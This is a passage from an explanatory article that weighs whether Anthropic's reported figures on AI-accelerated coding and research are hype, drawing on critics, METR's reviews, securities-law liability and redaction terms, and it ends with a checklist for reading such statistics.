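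Some critics see an attempt to shape regulation instead. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it plays up the dangers of AI to get rules that slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects the accusation. The Statesman presented it as a response to the pause proposal, but Nolan notes that Sacks had made it earlier. Sacks has also said the agenda could lead to a ban on open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Serenity, a pseudonymous market analyst quoted by 龙, interpreted Anthropic's real message as "let us lead, stop developing".

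Favaro and Clark did not propose a ban on open models, and the pause they described would bind Anthropic too, but this only partly answers Serenity's criticism. If every leading laboratory stopped training at once, Anthropic would keep its place at or near the top of the ranking and could go on selling its existing models. A coordinated pause would therefore hurt Anthropic less than it would hurt a company trying to catch up.

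Others doubt that Anthropic would ever stop. Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down", and that Dario Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Nolan recalls that in February Anthropic dropped its promise never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said then that stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone". The June report makes the same argument against a pause by a single company, so Anthropic was at least consistent. But it had replaced a binding promise with one that takes effect only if its rivals act. In September Amodei did call on the industry to slow down, which counts somewhat against Giansiracusa's view, though calling for a slowdown requires much less of a company than pausing does.

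Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, thinks it is a mistake to look for a single motive behind the June report. He found in it "a bit of navel-gazing, some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". He reportedly argues that an AI laboratory contains the marketers and lawyers of a trillion-dollar company, researchers who want to build the next model, and people who are truly worried about the future, and that all of them can want the same report published for different reasons.

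Anthropic's many qualifications are a good argument against reading the report as pure promotion. The company called its most striking number, the eightfold figure, an overstatement and attached similar warnings to the staff poll, the 52-fold speedup and the comparison with its researchers. However, the eightfold figure appears in the third paragraph, as an example of how AI is accelerating AI development, and the warning comes many paragraphs later, so journalists are more likely to repeat the figure than the warning.

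The stock market filings are stronger evidence that Anthropic stands by its numbers. Under US law, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over a false statement of an important fact in the registration statement, without proving that it meant to deceive them. Anthropic's lawyers must have known this, so it would have been reckless for the company to invent the figures it reported there, a share above 90% and a 45-fold rise.

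Legal liability gives readers only limited protection. It applies to the numbers in the filings, which cover the third quarter and September, whereas the June report described earlier months and may have used a different count. A number that is true by its own definition can also mislead someone who takes it for a measure of productivity. Finally, the filing presents these numbers in a warning about risk. Companies disclose risks partly to avoid later accusations of hiding them, so they have less reason to worry about making a risk sound large.

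Tom's Hardware called the June figures "self-reported and unaudited". It recalled that Anthropic's April claim that Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe software flaws later drew scrutiny because so much of it rested on a small sample checked by hand. Nobody outside Anthropic has since published a check of the line counts. The closest thing to one, METR's autumn assessment, examined how fast the models were improving, not how many lines Claude wrote. Its terms allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it was free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

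In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its framing, small sample and coarse questions. In September, Anthropic said it planned to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access like that of its own risk teams. The evaluators would monitor measurements such as the three Anthropic published that month, which do not include lines of code per engineer.

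One episode is hard to explain as hype. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR had read and which gave an estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A company that only wanted to impress investors would have rounded up. But Anthropic also had a reason to round down, because a doubling was the threshold for new obligations under its own safety policy.

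Together, these points make it very unlikely that Anthropic invented the figures. It had more room to influence readers by choosing what to count, which numbers to put first and which evidence to keep private. An outside audit would help most with those choices. The timing of the share sale is a reason to check the numbers carefully, but it can't show that any of them is wrong.

### Checks for the next headline

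- Find out what the percentage is a share of. Merged lines, all code including scripts, engineers and research work can each give a different number at the same company in the same month.
- With a multiple such as "eight times", look for the starting year, the unit, and whether it describes the average engineer or the typical one.
- Check the month the data describe as well as the date of the article.
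- See whether the number is a count, an estimate by staff or a grade from an AI judge. If the article calls it productivity, look for a comparison with the same people working without AI.
- Open the original and read the paragraph after the one with the number. In the body of Anthropic's June report, the warning about the eightfold rise is there.
- If an article or post quotes an executive, look for the recording or transcript.
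- Look for an outside group that has seen the data, and check whether it examined this number or a different one.
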